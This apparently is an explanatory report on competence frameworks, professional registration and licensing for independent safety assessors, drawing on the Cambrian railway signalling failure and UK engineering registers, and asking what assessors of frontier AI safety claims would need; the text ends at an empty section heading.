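# Competence Frameworks and Licensing for Assessors of Safety-Critical Systems, and What Frontier AI Would Need

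## What a safety assessor does and what a licence certifies

Engineers who build a signalling system, a nuclear plant or a military aircraft usually have to argue in writing that it is safe, and a safety assessor then judges whether the argument holds. Few outsiders can check the assessor's work, so somebody has to vouch for the assessor. Employers, professional bodies and licensing schemes do this, as does the law in some trades. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers publish claims that their most capable models pose acceptably low risk, and other people have to decide whether to believe them.

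### A signalling system in Wales

After a failure on the Cambrian lines in Wales, investigators published what the safety assessor had read, so the assessor's job there is documented in unusual detail. In 2011 Network Rail, which owns the line, finished commissioning a pilot of a European signalling system that replaces lineside signals with instructions sent by radio to a screen in the driver's cab. Ansaldo STS supplied the equipment, and Lloyd's Register Rail was the independent safety assessor. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the European specification did not apply to GEST, the server and terminal on which signallers enter temporary speed restrictions. Network Rail therefore had to base its acceptance of GEST on a safety case, which its own rules required the assessor to review before a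 panel of Network Rail experts decided.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Lloyd's Register Rail received a safety case for the whole control system, which contained a safety report on GEST. That report relied on an analysis of how the Cambrian version differed from one that Ansaldo was building for a French high-speed line. The argument was that the French product met its safety requirements and that the changes made for Wales did not compromise this, so the case for GEST depended almost entirely on the French product.

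The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, recorded an observation in its most serious category that it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version, and asked Ansaldo for one. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because the French client, the national railway SNCF, had not required one. Instead, it sent SNCF's comments on a document covering the entire French system. Five of the comments concerned GEST, and Ansaldo's answers had closed all five. Lloyd's Register Rail could have asked for more or passed the matter to Network Rail's panel, but it closed the observation.

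But the French design was unfinished. Ansaldo later changed it to keep speed restrictions in memory that survives a restart, but did not change the Cambrian version. After every restart in Wales, GEST had to send the restrictions to the signalling computer again, and a signaller had to check them on the terminal before trains could run. Railway engineers grade safety functions on four integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. GEST met level 2 and the specification required level 4, so Ansaldo relied on the signaller's check to make up the difference. That check only works if the terminal gets its information by a separate route from the upload, but a single thread of the server's program handled both.

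On the evening of 19 October 2017 that strand stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. The signalling computer restarted without the restrictions, but the terminal still showed them in green. Four trains ran over the line the next morning without an accident, though one went at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction that protected people using a level crossing.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch does not assign blame. It found only that the panel might have demanded more assurance if Lloyd's Register Rail had pressed Ansaldo or left the observation open. Network Rail had also not asked the assessor to critically examine GEST's requirements specifications, which should have recorded the need for a separate route. Still, the assessor asked the right question but accepted an answer to a different question. The investigators remind assessors to understand the scope and thoroughness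 of another body's review before relying on it.

### Checking, asking and signing

Britain's standing description of the job, *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), defines it as judging whether the safety requirements suit the system's planned use and whether the system meets them. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group, which four engineering and computing bodies support, wrote the description. From here on, an assessor means anyone who judges a safety claim or safety case made by someone else. An independent safety assessor is separate from the people who design, develop or operate the system. How much separation is enough depends on the standard and the danger. Personal liability for a bad judgement is a different question.

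An assessor first decides how thorough the review should be. *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (Independent Safety Assurance Working Group, 2016) bases that decision on how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and on the worst harm the system could cause. It does not use the risk figure in the safety case, because that figure might be low only as a result of a large mistake, and an assessor who trusted it would plan a light review that might miss the mistake. The guidance lists novel technology, complexity and the reuse of older components as factors that make errors more likely. The Cambrian GEST was a reused product in a type of signalling new to Network Rail, so an assessor following the guidance today would have at least two reasons to review it closely.

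How an assessor examines evidence in depth depends on the kind of evidence. An assessor can check a calculation lightly by judging whether the answer looks plausible, or rigorously by repeating it, perhaps by another method. For tests, a light check means looking over the results. In a more rigorous check, the assessor considers whether the tests covered the right conditions and whether the testers ran them properly, and may go and watch. The test that should have caught the GEST fault had no check for whether the display stayed correct. Assessors also interview staff and audit whether the project followed its own plans.

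Nobody can do all this for every line of a large safety case. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use 01* describes assessment by sampling and by "vertical slice", which means following one strand of the argument from the top claim down to the raw evidence. The assessor chooses which strands to follow according to risk. The aim is an expert judgement, and two good assessors could reasonably choose different strands.

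The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group expects the assessor to conclude with a clear statement that the system meets its safety requirements or will meet them. The assessor may do this by endorsing the safety case. The Cambrian case shows why a reader would also want to know which parts of the system's life the assessment covered. For railway signalling, the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, expects the report to define these parts, as set out in its *Requirement on the content of an assessment report* (2009).

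An assessor's job is difficult partly because of the conduct it requires. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) contains ten duties, several of which can conflict. Assessors should avoid delaying the client's project, but never by making the assessment inadequate. They may explain what a standard means, but an assessor who recommends a particular design option has an interest in it and can no longer judge it impartially. If the client rejects a finding, the assessor must try to make sure that the people responsible for safety still hear about it.

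This work requires competence, which here means the ability to do a defined task successfully and safely, including knowing the limits of one's own ability. Someone who can assess a signalling interlocking may be unable to assess a reactor. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group doubts that one person will have enough competence to assess a complex system alone, and expects a team under a lead assessor who would typically be a Chartered Engineer or equivalent. The Engineering Council, which keeps the national register of engineers, asks applicants on its page *Our professional titles* to demonstrate that they can do professional work "to the necessary standards" and that they are committed to staying competent.

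Assessors do not have to enter the field that way, though. In its papers of 2011 and 2012, the working group described no single route to becoming an independent safety assessor and no central list of assessors, and acknowledged that some assessors belong to no professional body.

### Five arrangements that people confuse

People often use the names of different arrangements for vouching for competence interchangeably, but the arrangements differ in what they cover and what the holder gets.

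| Arrangement | Covers | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence framework | A role | A written list of what people in the role must know and be able to do, usually with levels and the evidence expected | The working group's framework for assessors |
| Professional registration | A person | Entry on a register after review by qualified peers, with duties of conduct and continued learning | Chartered Engineer |
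| Certification of persons | A person | A certifying body's formal statement that a named person meets a published competence standard | Certificates for non-destructive testing |
| Licence | A person and a kind of work | Permission to do that work, which can be time-limited and withdrawn | Railway signalling licences |
| Accreditation | An organisation | A formal finding, usually by a national body, that the organisation is competent to certify, test or inspect | An accredited safety assessment service |

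A competence framework grants no status until someone applies it. In the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), that is mostly the employer or the client. Registration as a Chartered Engineer shows that an engineer has satisfied peers about his or her engineering in general, but the engineer may never have read a safety case. A licence is narrower because it specifies the work it covers, and it can be required by law, contract or industry rule.

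"Certification" is the most confusing term. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes professional certification as an opportunity for a person to develop knowledge and expertise, which makes it sound like a training course. The international standard, ISO's *Conformity assessment — General requirements for bodies operating certification of persons* (2026), treats certification as assurance that a person meets a scheme's requirements, and confidence in it depends on assessment and periodic re-assessment. A certificate for finishing a training course is not certification in this sense.

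People also treat an organisation's accreditation as if it certified the individual assessor. Ricardo, the successor to Lloyd's Register Rail, told the Cambrian investigators that it had revised its assessment processes as part of becoming a service accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. Its assessors now check more systematically that a project has written down the assumptions behind its safety argument, which is directly relevant to what happened in Wales. Accreditors usually look at the competence of individual assessors too, but they accredit the company, so a client still has to ask which assessors will do the work.

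Three international standards sit behind these arrangements:

- ISO/IEC 17024 governs bodies that certify persons.
- ISO/IEC 17020 governs bodies that carry out inspection, which means examining an item and determining whether it conforms to requirements.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that audit and certify management systems, such as a company's procedures for controlling quality.

Europe's rail assessment bodies work under the inspection standard. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* records that new editions of the first two standards came out in spring 2026. Accreditors use them to judge the organisations concerned. None of the three contains a syllabus for safety assessors. ISO/IEC 17024 requires a certifying body to have a certification scheme before it certifies anyone, and somebody has to write that scheme for the occupation.

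### Protected titles and reserved work

A protected title is a professional title only registered people may lawfully use. A reserved function is work only registered or licensed people may lawfully do. Either can exist without the other. Anyone in the UK may call themselves an engineer, and the Engineering Council says in its *FAQs* that regulating such a common word would be impractical. Only people on the register may use the title "Chartered Engineer", and the Council goes to court over misuse. The law restricts the title "architect", but anyone may offer architectural services under another name.

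Reserved work is the stronger restriction, and in Britain it covers only some areas of engineering. The Engineering Council's *Recognition in the UK* lists gas fitting, aircraft maintenance, reservoir design and inspection, work on higher-risk buildings and about a dozen other areas. Some of this work is reserved by statute and some by industry standards. Railway signalling is on the list because the signalling engineers' own institution runs a licensing scheme, so it is not reserved in the strict legal sense.

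The list does not include independent safety assessment as an occupation. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group describes an assessor as mandatory for safety-critical systems on UK railways, but a duty to commission an assessment does not license the person who carries it out. A legislator who wants better assessors has to decide whether to restrict the title, the work, or the organisations that may sell it.

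### Frontier AI and the three questions

A frontier AI safety claim is a developer's statement, with its evidence, that one of the most capable general-purpose models poses acceptably low risk. The developers' own employees do much of the work of judging these claims. Staff at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also judge them, as do non-profit evaluators such as METR, which has reviewed developers' risk reports. None of these assessors needed a licence at the end of 2026. Certificates do exist in the wider field of AI assurance, which covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted, but in September 2025 the UK government found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

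Whether that should change depends on three questions, and people who have thought about assessors in older industries disagree on all of them.

Lloyd's Register Rail knew enough to spot the gap in the GEST safety case but closed its observation anyway. This suggests that credentials may not improve judgement, the part of the job that matters. But they may help in other ways, since the accreditation process that followed pushed the firm towards more systematic checks. The investigators did not test whether those checks catch more errors.

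An examination for AI assessors needs settled knowledge to test, and there may not be enough yet. The Cambrian assessor could see that a document was missing because a European standard, EN 50129, lists the kinds of safety case a signalling project should produce. The UK government describes technical standards for AI systems and their assurance as still developing, so an examiner would have to decide which answers are right while researchers still disagree.

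An examination can establish whether a candidate knows EN 50129. It is much harder to test the candidate's judgement, such as whether they would have kept the observation open when the supplier had sent a plausible reply and the project was waiting. The Cambrian system ran for more than six years after commissioning before a restart exposed the fault, and until then the decision to close the observation looked sound.

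## Competence judged by the employer, using the IET criteria

An examiner cannot easily find out whether an assessor would have kept the Cambrian observation open, but a manager who has watched that assessor on other projects may have a good idea. This is the main reason to let the organisation that employs or hires the assessor judge their competence. On this view, an assessor is competent for a particular role in a particular setting, so whoever judges them has to know both.

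*Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two examples. Someone who can make wiring connections from a diagram can do it almost anywhere, and an outside body can readily test and certify that skill. But a programmer who writes engine-management software for vehicles may not know how a computer-based suspension can fail. Until they do, HSE would not consider them fully competent to write software for one, even in the same industry. An assessor is closer to the programmer, because someone who does not know how a system can fail is unlikely to notice that a safety case has left a failure out.

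### The Blue Book, the Red Book and the 2016 code

Employers can judge people against *Competence Criteria for Safety-Related System Practitioners*, published in 1999 by the Institution of Electrical Engineers, a forerunner of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). It had developed the criteria with the British Computer Society (BCS), at HSE's request. The newsletter Safety Systems (2007) reported that the IET had rewritten them to fit new guidance on managing competence from HSE, the IET and the BCS. Engineers call the criteria the Blue Book and the guidance the Red Book. The wiring and suspension examples are in the Red Book.

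*How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety?* (Generowicz, 2013) lists all twelve units in the Blue Book. One is independent safety assessment, and others include hazard and risk analysis, software, maintenance and procurement. Each unit has tasks and attributes. The software unit's tasks, for example, include coding and analysing the code, and its attributes include knowledge of the application, team working and openness.

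The Red Book explains how an employer should use such criteria, but it contains none of its own. HSE lets employers borrow a set or write one. The guidance has 15 principles in four phases:

- **Plan (principle 1).** The employer decides which work the system covers, according to the risk if someone does it badly.
- **Design (2 and 3).** The employer chooses the criteria and the procedures for applying them.
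- **Operate (4 to 13).** The employer recruits, assesses, trains and monitors people, gives them only work they are competent to do, and responds when they fail. The same discipline applies to managers, suppliers and the people who judge everyone else's competence.
- **Audit and review (14 and 15).** The employer checks that the system works and corrects it.

Each person's record should show which criteria they met, in what context, with what restrictions and for how long the result is valid. Staff should be free to refuse work outside what their record covers. HSE also warns against treating a certificate as a substitute for the employer's own assessment. A certificate can reduce the work of that assessment, but the employer should ask, for instance, whether the holder took the test straight after the course, when it may have measured only short-term memory.

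The expiry date matters because experienced people can get worse without noticing. HSE describes how a newcomer starts out unaware of their limits, discovers them, and eventually works well by habit. Technology then changes or bad habits develop, and the person is again unaware of what they cannot do. Monitoring and reassessment are meant to catch this.

Following the Red Book is voluntary, but an organisation that does so will normally be doing enough to comply with the law that HSE enforces in Great Britain. HSE's inspectors may also cite it as an example of good practice.

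In July 2014 the consultant Sandom (2014), in *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, asked a mailing list of safety engineers whether the Blue Book needed revising, because the IET was preparing a case for a revision. The result was the IET's *Code of Practice* (2016), which appears to be the latest edition. Employers can use the 138-page book to build a competence scheme, recruit against it and show clients and regulators that they have one. The IET's *Guidance Framework for Competence Management* (2022) is a separate 20-page guide for all kinds of engineering organisations.

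### What IEC 61508 requires

Employers who follow IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, have a further reason to do this work. The second edition of its first part, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), replaced one from 1998. *A fresh approach to functional safety*, which Curtis (2011) wrote for Siemens, explains that under the new edition an organisation must identify everyone who carries out a defined safety activity, and all of them must be competent for their duties. The first edition had made competence mandatory only for functional safety assessment, which is roughly the assessor's job, and recommended it for everyone else.

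Clause 6, on the management of functional safety, requires competence to be relevant to the person's specific duties, and requires the organisation to take account of their responsibilities and how much supervision they need. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* add that an organisation's procedures must cover refreshing, updating and reassessing competence. Someone who installs a pressure transmitter has to be competent to do that, but does not have to be an expert.

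But as Generowicz points out, the standard does not specify how to define or assess competence. It has two tables of minimum levels of independence for assessors, but none of minimum competence. A company can therefore meet the requirement with criteria it wrote and applied itself. The most detailed ready-made criteria are in the IET's documents.

### The fifteen competences of an assessor

The Blue Book's unit on independent safety assessment contains fifteen competences, numbered ISA1 to ISA15. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group built its own framework for assessors around them and first issued it in 2009. Kinnersly and Spalding (2010) report in *Code of Practice and Competencies for ISAs* that experience with assessors and a growing awareness of their potential liabilities had suggested a need for the framework.

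The framework divides what an assessor needs into technical skills, behaviour and knowledge. The fifteen competences fall under the first two.

| Part of the framework | Competences from the Blue Book's assessor unit |
|---|---|
| Technical: understanding safety principles | Functional safety practices (ISA13); principles of functional safety assurance (ISA14) |
| Technical: assessment and auditing | Scope and context appreciation (ISA1); assessment strategy selection (ISA2); planning (ISA3); safety auditing (ISA4); reviewing safety documentation (ISA5); assessing safety analysis (ISA6) |
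| Technical: general skills | Producing assessment reports (ISA8) |
| Behaviour | Forming a judgement (ISA7); managing outcomes (ISA9); working methodically (ISA10); eliciting information (ISA11); communicating effectively (ISA12); professional standing and integrity (ISA15) |

Technical skills also include the methods engineers use to build a safety argument. The working group refers to other Blue Book units for these, such as hazard and risk analysis. An assessor does not always have to be able to carry out the method. In a HAZOP study, for example, a team works through a design looking for harmful deviations from its intended operation. An assessor may never have run one, but it helps to understand what a good one looks like.

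The third part, knowledge, covers the technology, the industry, the relevant law and standards, and other disciplines such as software and human factors. None of the fifteen competences covers these, so someone could satisfy the whole assessor unit and still know too little about signalling systems to assess one.

The working group classes forming a judgement as a behavioural competence, and says that clients hiring an assessor do not usually specify behavioural competences. Such a client would leave out six of the fifteen competences, including judgement and integrity. In Wales, Lloyd's Register Rail noticed that a document was missing, as a technical competence like ISA5 should ensure, but accepting the supplier's substitute was a matter of judgement. The working group expects the assessor's employer to include behaviour in its own requirements, so the client usually has to rely on the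 employer to assess it.

### Levels and evidence

The working group borrows three levels from the Blue Book:

- A **supervised practitioner** knows enough good practice to do the work without placing an excessive burden on whoever checks it. They may never have worked on a safety-related project.
- A **practitioner** has enough knowledge and demonstrated experience to work without detailed supervision, and keeps up with developments.
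- An **expert** understands why people do things in a certain way and can take overall responsibility. They know how earlier systems failed and can work in novel situations.

The criteria turn these descriptions into requirements a reviewer can check. For the task of defining a project's scope, a supervised practitioner has to be able to identify the information needed and describe how to get it. A practitioner has to show, from design documents, working notes or minutes, how people collected the information on real projects. An expert has to meet the same criterion, so the reviewer has to use the general descriptions to tell experts from practitioners on this task.

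An assessor can support a claim of competence with projects described in a CV, training records, and qualifications such as a unit of a master's degree in safety. The working group also accepts contributions to peer-reviewed papers, standards and safety committees. It considers training useful evidence but never sufficient on its own. These forms of evidence show what an assessor has done and studied, but not directly how often the assessor was right. The Red Book goes a little further by asking employers to collect evidence of past shortfalls and any improvement since.

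The lead assessor usually needs higher levels of competence, and the client may also ask for a set number of years as an assessor in the industry or for Chartered Engineer status. The working group requires the team as a whole to have the necessary competence, so the other members can each cover part of it. Subcontractors have to meet the same requirements. The assessors should justify their competence in writing, for example in the assessment plan, and show that it matches the system.

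A buyer should specify and check competence more rigorously if a failure would do more harm, if the required integrity level is higher, or if the design, the design procedures or the application are novel or untried. This is sensible, but it means the buyer has to be most rigorous when there are the fewest relevant past projects to look at.

### Hiring an assessor for driverless cranes

Suppose a port wants to buy driverless cranes that stop whenever a person enters the yard. Software combines readings from laser scanners and radio tags to decide whether the yard is clear. No port has used the system before, and a wrong decision could kill someone.

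The port starts by describing the system, how its supplier is developing it, and the environment where it will work, then uses the framework to turn that description into requirements. The organisation using the framework chooses the levels, so the ones below are only one reasonable choice.

| What the port knows | Competences it asks for | Level | Evidence it could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has used the system before | Scope and context appreciation (ISA1); assessment strategy selection (ISA2) | Expert | A past assessment of an untried design, with reasons for what the assessor chose to examine |
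| A wrong decision could kill | Hazard and risk analysis; assessing safety analysis (ISA6) | Expert | Hazard studies that the assessor reviewed, and the problems found |
| Software makes the decision | Software realisation; reviewing safety documentation (ISA5) | Practitioner | Projects where the person analysed code at a similar integrity level |
| Drivers will become supervisors of automatic cranes | Human factors safety engineering | Practitioner | Work on a system where staff had to step in when automation failed |
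| The cranes work in a busy yard | Knowledge of cranes, ports, IEC 61508 and workplace safety law | Practitioner | Port projects, or work on a relevant standards committee |

Next the port invites bids. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) tells buyers to declare any feature that may need unusual competence. The port should therefore state at the outset that the software combines two kinds of sensor, and give the integrity levels of the safety functions, because both affect the assessment's length and cost.

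One bidder offers a lead who has assessed railway signalling for fifteen years and a software specialist from the car industry. Both are strong candidates, but neither knows how cranes fail. As with HSE's suspension problem, the port should not assume that their experience transfers. The bidder can fill the gap by adding a crane engineer. He has never assessed anything, so he joins as a supervised practitioner and the lead checks his work. The Blue Book allows this, since a reviewer may accept technical skills gained on projects unrelated to safety.

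The port then checks the CVs and training records and interviews the team. Buyers do not usually specify behaviour, but the port would be wise to ask about it in the interviews. It could ask the lead to describe a finding that a supplier wanted closed, what the supplier sent in reply, and why the lead accepted or rejected that reply. The port would learn more from a good answer than from a list of projects, though the answer would not prove that the lead will judge the cranes well.

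Finally, the contract should protect the assessor's judgement. The ISA Working Group says that payment must not depend on the client accepting the report's conclusions. The contract should also guard against the port interviewing one lead assessor and being given another. The group wants the supplier to do its best to provide the same assessor throughout, and an adequately competent replacement if that becomes impossible.

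### Why leave it to the employer

An employer can ask for exactly what the task needs. A certificate issued in advance has to suit many jobs, so it would probably not cover the port's mix of software, cranes and changing human roles. When technology changes, an employer can also add a criterion as soon as one of its engineers sees the need, while an examining body has to agree on a syllabus first. HSE expects employers to watch for changes in technology and revise their criteria and reassessment schedules accordingly.

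An employer can also see skills that an examination cannot test. Generowicz, who holds an expert-level certificate himself, accepts that examinations can test knowledge of standards and the ability to calculate failure probabilities. But he thinks it impracticable to use them to test whether someone can judge how relevant failure data are, inspect software or work out how a change affects safety. These tasks are much closer to an assessor's daily work.

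Generowicz's own firm, the Australian consultancy I&E Systems, has used the IET criteria since 2004, though it replaced the IET's three levels with four of its own. Its engineers claim competences, and a qualified reviewer checks the evidence. For each project, a manager matches people to activities and assigns supervisors where needed. People under supervision may not sign documents as approved. Generowicz reports that the criteria work well in practice, but he does not compare the firm's error rate before and after adopting them, or with the error rate of firms that rely on certificates. His account shows that an employer can run such a system for years, but it does not show whether the system improves judgement.

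The employer's advantage also depends on seeing the consequences of people's decisions. A manager may soon learn that a programmer writes poor code. But Lloyd's Register Rail could have watched its assessors closely for years after the Cambrian project without seeing any reason to doubt their decision. To find such mistakes earlier, an employer would need to have a second assessor repeat some of the work.

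### The objections

The 61508 Association reports that many people found the IET's code "daunting", and that many feel the same about setting up a competence management system at all. It advises them to take the useful parts of the code, make a start and review the result regularly. HSE says the effort should be in proportion to the risk. Generowicz found the earlier Blue Book easy to apply, but he had used it for nine years. The IET's 20-page guide makes it easier to get started, but it covers all of engineering and cannot replace detailed criteria for assessors, which a small firm still has to find or write.

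Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, thought the Blue Book had deeper faults. His reply to the 2014 consultation, *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners* (Rae, 2014), called its three levels unworkable. He imagined a technique called "flobbing" and pointed out that doing it, teaching it, buying it and reviewing it are separate abilities, which people acquire and demonstrate in different ways. An expert flobber may be a poor reviewer of flobbing, which is a good reason not to hire an assessor based on a career in design. But the Blue Book treats assessment as a separate unit, and an employer can give the same person different levels for different tasks. Rae's objection therefore applies best to employers who label a person an "expert" without saying at which tasks.

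He also argued that guidelines without a proper scheme behind them will always be too vague, and that people need a way to demonstrate competence that carries over between employers. Under the employer's system, no outsider has to check the result. The employer also sells the assessor's time, so it has a financial reason to find the assessor competent. HSE tells employers to guard against conflicts of interest among those who judge staff, but this safeguard also depends on the employer.

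Sandom disagreed with Rae in a message quoted in full in *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners* (tracyinoz, 2014). He thought that most organisations are responsible for the competence of their own safety staff and need guidelines as a starting point. He also thought that a single body with the power to decide who is competent would turn safety engineering into a "closed shop", and he suspected that some organisations wanted that power to expand their influence. His warning about licensing bodies is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint that an employer can judge competence badly without anyone noticing.

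A practitioner on the list, tracyinoz, described two projects that show how widely employers' assessments of competence can vary. On one, the team listed the technical competences the project needed, and a panel scored each person against them. The regulator wanted separate evidence for the people who designed the overhead electrical structure and the people who tested it, even though they might have the same degrees. On the other project, the safety case mentioned some CVs that a reviewer could see on request. Both approaches left the judgement to the people running the project, but the second involved little assessment.

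Outside bodies can check how an employer judges competence without licensing anyone. Curtis describes CASS, a method by which certification bodies examine how a company manages functional safety, including its competence management system. Such an audit should catch a project whose only evidence of competence is CVs, but it is less likely to catch a panel that follows the procedure and still misjudges an assessor.

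The buyer's own competence is a harder problem. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group says that whoever decides whether an assessor is competent should be competent to make that decision. A port buying its first driverless cranes may have nobody with that competence. The group suggests hiring a safety adviser, but then the port has to judge the adviser. This need not lead to an endless chain of advisers, because judging competence is a skill of its own and the adviser does not have to know as much about the cranes as the assessors do. In an established industry, the port could also ask the assessors' previous clients. In a new field, such as the assessment of frontier AI, a buyer may find few previous clients to ask, and those clients may not yet know whether their assessors were right.

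## Registration by fellow engineers at the Engineering Council

A port that cannot judge a bidder's assessors could ask whether they are Chartered Engineers. If they are, other engineers have read about their work, interviewed them and put them on a national register. Those reviewers judged whether each person was a competent engineer who would behave properly. They did not consider work on cranes in particular, and left it to each engineer to turn down unsuitable work.

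Leaving that choice to the engineer makes sense because no reviewer can foresee every job in a career, while the engineer can compare each new job with past work. But this only works if engineers know their limits and admit them, even when a client is ready to pay.

### From Royal Charter to registrant

A Royal Charter gives the Engineering Council its powers. The Council sets the standards, keeps the register, and licenses engineering institutions such as the IET to assess applicants. The Engineering Council's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025* reports 40 licensed institutions and 211,574 registrants at the end of that year. Chartered Engineers made up 78% of registrants.

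The institutions must follow the Engineering Council's *Regulations for Registration* (2025). An institution can adapt the national standard to its own technologies, but its version must still meet the original, and the Council's Quality Assurance Committee must authorise it. The committee also audits how institutions apply the rules. In 2025 the Council carried out 13 licence reviews.

### UK-SPEC and the professional review

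The fourth edition of UK-SPEC, the national standard, describes three titles (Engineering Council, 2020). A fourth title, for information technology technicians, has its own standard.

| Title | Typical work | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering Technician (EngTech) | Applies proven techniques to practical problems | The institution decides |
| Incorporated Engineer (IEng) | Maintains and manages current and developing technology | Compulsory |
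| Chartered Engineer (CEng) | Solves complex problems with new or existing technology | Compulsory |

Applicants for all three have to show competence in the same five areas, at different levels:

- **A.** Knowledge and understanding
- **B.** Design, development and solving engineering problems
- **C.** Responsibility, management and leadership
- **D.** Communication and interpersonal skills
- **E.** Professional commitment, which includes safe working, ethics and continued learning

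The applicant sends the institution a career history, a training record and written evidence for each competence. UK-SPEC suggests using examples from two or three projects. Two trained assessors, both registrants, review the evidence and interview the applicant. At least one must hold the title the applicant is seeking or a higher one, and at least one must have relevant engineering experience.

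The assessors then report to a committee on which registrants have a majority. The committee makes the decision, but it cannot award a title unless both assessors recommend it, and it cannot pass anyone conditionally. Someone who fails can appeal against how the institution ran the review, but not against the judgement itself.

Chartered Engineers usually have an accredited master's degree in engineering, or a bachelor's degree followed by a master's. People without the standard degree can show that they learned the same things another way, such as at work. The institution may ask them for a technical report, which can draw on documents from their job. They have to explain which engineering principles they applied and what they learned. A report purely about management does not count. Two registrants assess the report and interview the applicant about it, separately from the main review.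 This route would matter in a field like AI safety, where many capable people have no engineering degree.

To stay on the register, engineers must remain members of an institution, pay a yearly fee, follow its code of conduct and record their continuing professional development (CPD), the learning that keeps them up to date. Institutions check samples of these records, and in 2025 the Council introduced a minimum sample size. However, a Chartered Engineer does not have to pass the review again.

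The codes of conduct are based on a statement of ethical principles that the Council shares with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The latest version has five principles, according to IGEM's *Engineering council publishes updated Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026). Under the new one, given in Health Estate Journal's *Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering update ethical guidance*, engineers should anticipate the misuse of technology and take proportionate precautions where harm could be serious or irreversible. A registered engineer who worked on frontier AI would already have this duty.

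### Can a Chartered Engineer assess a safety case?

Some Chartered Engineers can assess safety-critical systems, but the title does not show which ones. UK-SPEC expects Chartered Engineers to understand the safety implications of their own work, whereas an assessor judges someone else's. The closest match to an assessor's work is in area B, where one suggested piece of evidence is an evaluation of an existing design that identifies faults or possible improvements. An experienced signalling assessor could use past assessments as evidence. But the suggestions are optional, so a pump designer could earn the same title with different evidence.

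Chartered status is still useful to a client. It means that two engineers have questioned the holder about real projects and were satisfied with the answers, and that the holder can deal with difficult technical problems, has led significant work and has accepted duties of conduct. An assessor needs all of this. But the Cambrian assessor also had to decide whether a client's comments on a French design could replace an independent assessment of it. An interviewer following UK-SPEC has no particular reason to ask about a decision like that, though one who worked in signalling might. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group therefore has good reason to want more than Chartered status from a lead assessor.

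### The register for higher-risk buildings

The Council has tried to solve a similar problem in construction. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017, Dame Judith Hackitt reviewed building regulations for the government. She found that the industry had inconsistent ways of making sure people working on towers like Grenfell were competent. The Building Safety Act 2022 now requires the people responsible for higher-risk buildings, which are mostly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, to appoint competent people.

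The Engineering Council responded with the *UK Standard for Professional Engineering Competence and Commitment Contextualised for Higher-Risk Buildings* (2025), or UK-SPEC HRB. It keeps the five areas of competence and adds the knowledge needed for these buildings, such as how fire spreads, how people behave when they escape, and how alarms, lifts and smoke control work together. Applicants can be technicians, Incorporated Engineers or Chartered Engineers. They choose the core standard or one of four annexes, on fire, structures, building services or facades. All applicants, including technicians, have an interview.

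For structural engineers, the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) and the Institution of Civil Engineers run the review together. IStructE's *HRB Structures Register* (2026) sets out what a Chartered applicant has to do:

- Have at least five years' experience since reaching the relevant professional grade.
- Submit a CV, five experience reports and a portfolio of up to 300 pages, all of it the applicant's own work.
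- Give a short talk and answer questions from two reviewers in an online interview of about 60 to 90 minutes.
- Satisfy the reviewers in all 21 competence areas.

Someone who fails five or fewer areas can be reassessed in only those areas within three years. Anyone who fails six or more has to repeat the whole review.

Each area has a minimum level: knowledge, experience or ability. Chartered applicants need "ability", the highest level, in the areas on technical knowledge and design, but only "experience" in using systems to challenge bad practice and report safety risks. I would not copy this for assessors, who have to report problems that a client may not want to hear, though it may be reasonable for designers.

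The standard also tests the honesty that registration depends on. IStructE's guidance for technicians, *HRB Structures Register* (2025), requires "ability" in only a few areas, one of which is recognising the limits of one's own and other people's competence.

Registration lasts five years. To renew, engineers submit a new portfolio with evidence of their competence since their last review and a record of relevant CPD. Reviewers interview the marginal cases and a sample of the strong ones, without telling anyone why they were chosen. An engineer who does not renew leaves this register but keeps any ordinary title. No one yet knows how well this will work. In late 2025, Chris O'Regan, co-chair of the structural register, told North in *Experts in Risk* that the mechanics of renewal were the committee's next big task.

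The Council does not appear to have published how many people are on the register, but at least one of the five institutions licensed to assess for it has admitted very few. In *Assuring fire safety competence*, Farrell interviewed the first two engineers to register through the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE), from a first group of ten applicants. A third had joined by July 2026, more than a year after the register's formal launch (News on the Block, *Whitecode Consulting’s Dean Loizou becomes third engineer in the UK*, 2026). The total across all institutions must be higher, because others started earlier. The Council announced the successful applicants from two of them in October 2024 (*First successful applicants assessed for Higher-Risk Buildings registration*, 2024).

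A client can learn much more from the new register than from the title "Chartered Engineer", but the register is still mainly for people who design and maintain buildings. O'Regan expects anyone altering a building to read its safety case first and check the changes against it. That requires an engineer to use a safety case, which is easier than judging whether one is sound.

The Council's rules would allow a similar standard for safety assessors, since the Council and its institutions can derive specialist standards from UK-SPEC. Setting one up might take a long time, though. The register for higher-risk buildings needed the approval of the Privy Council, which advises the monarch, and formally opened almost eight years after the fire.

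### AI in the Standards Review

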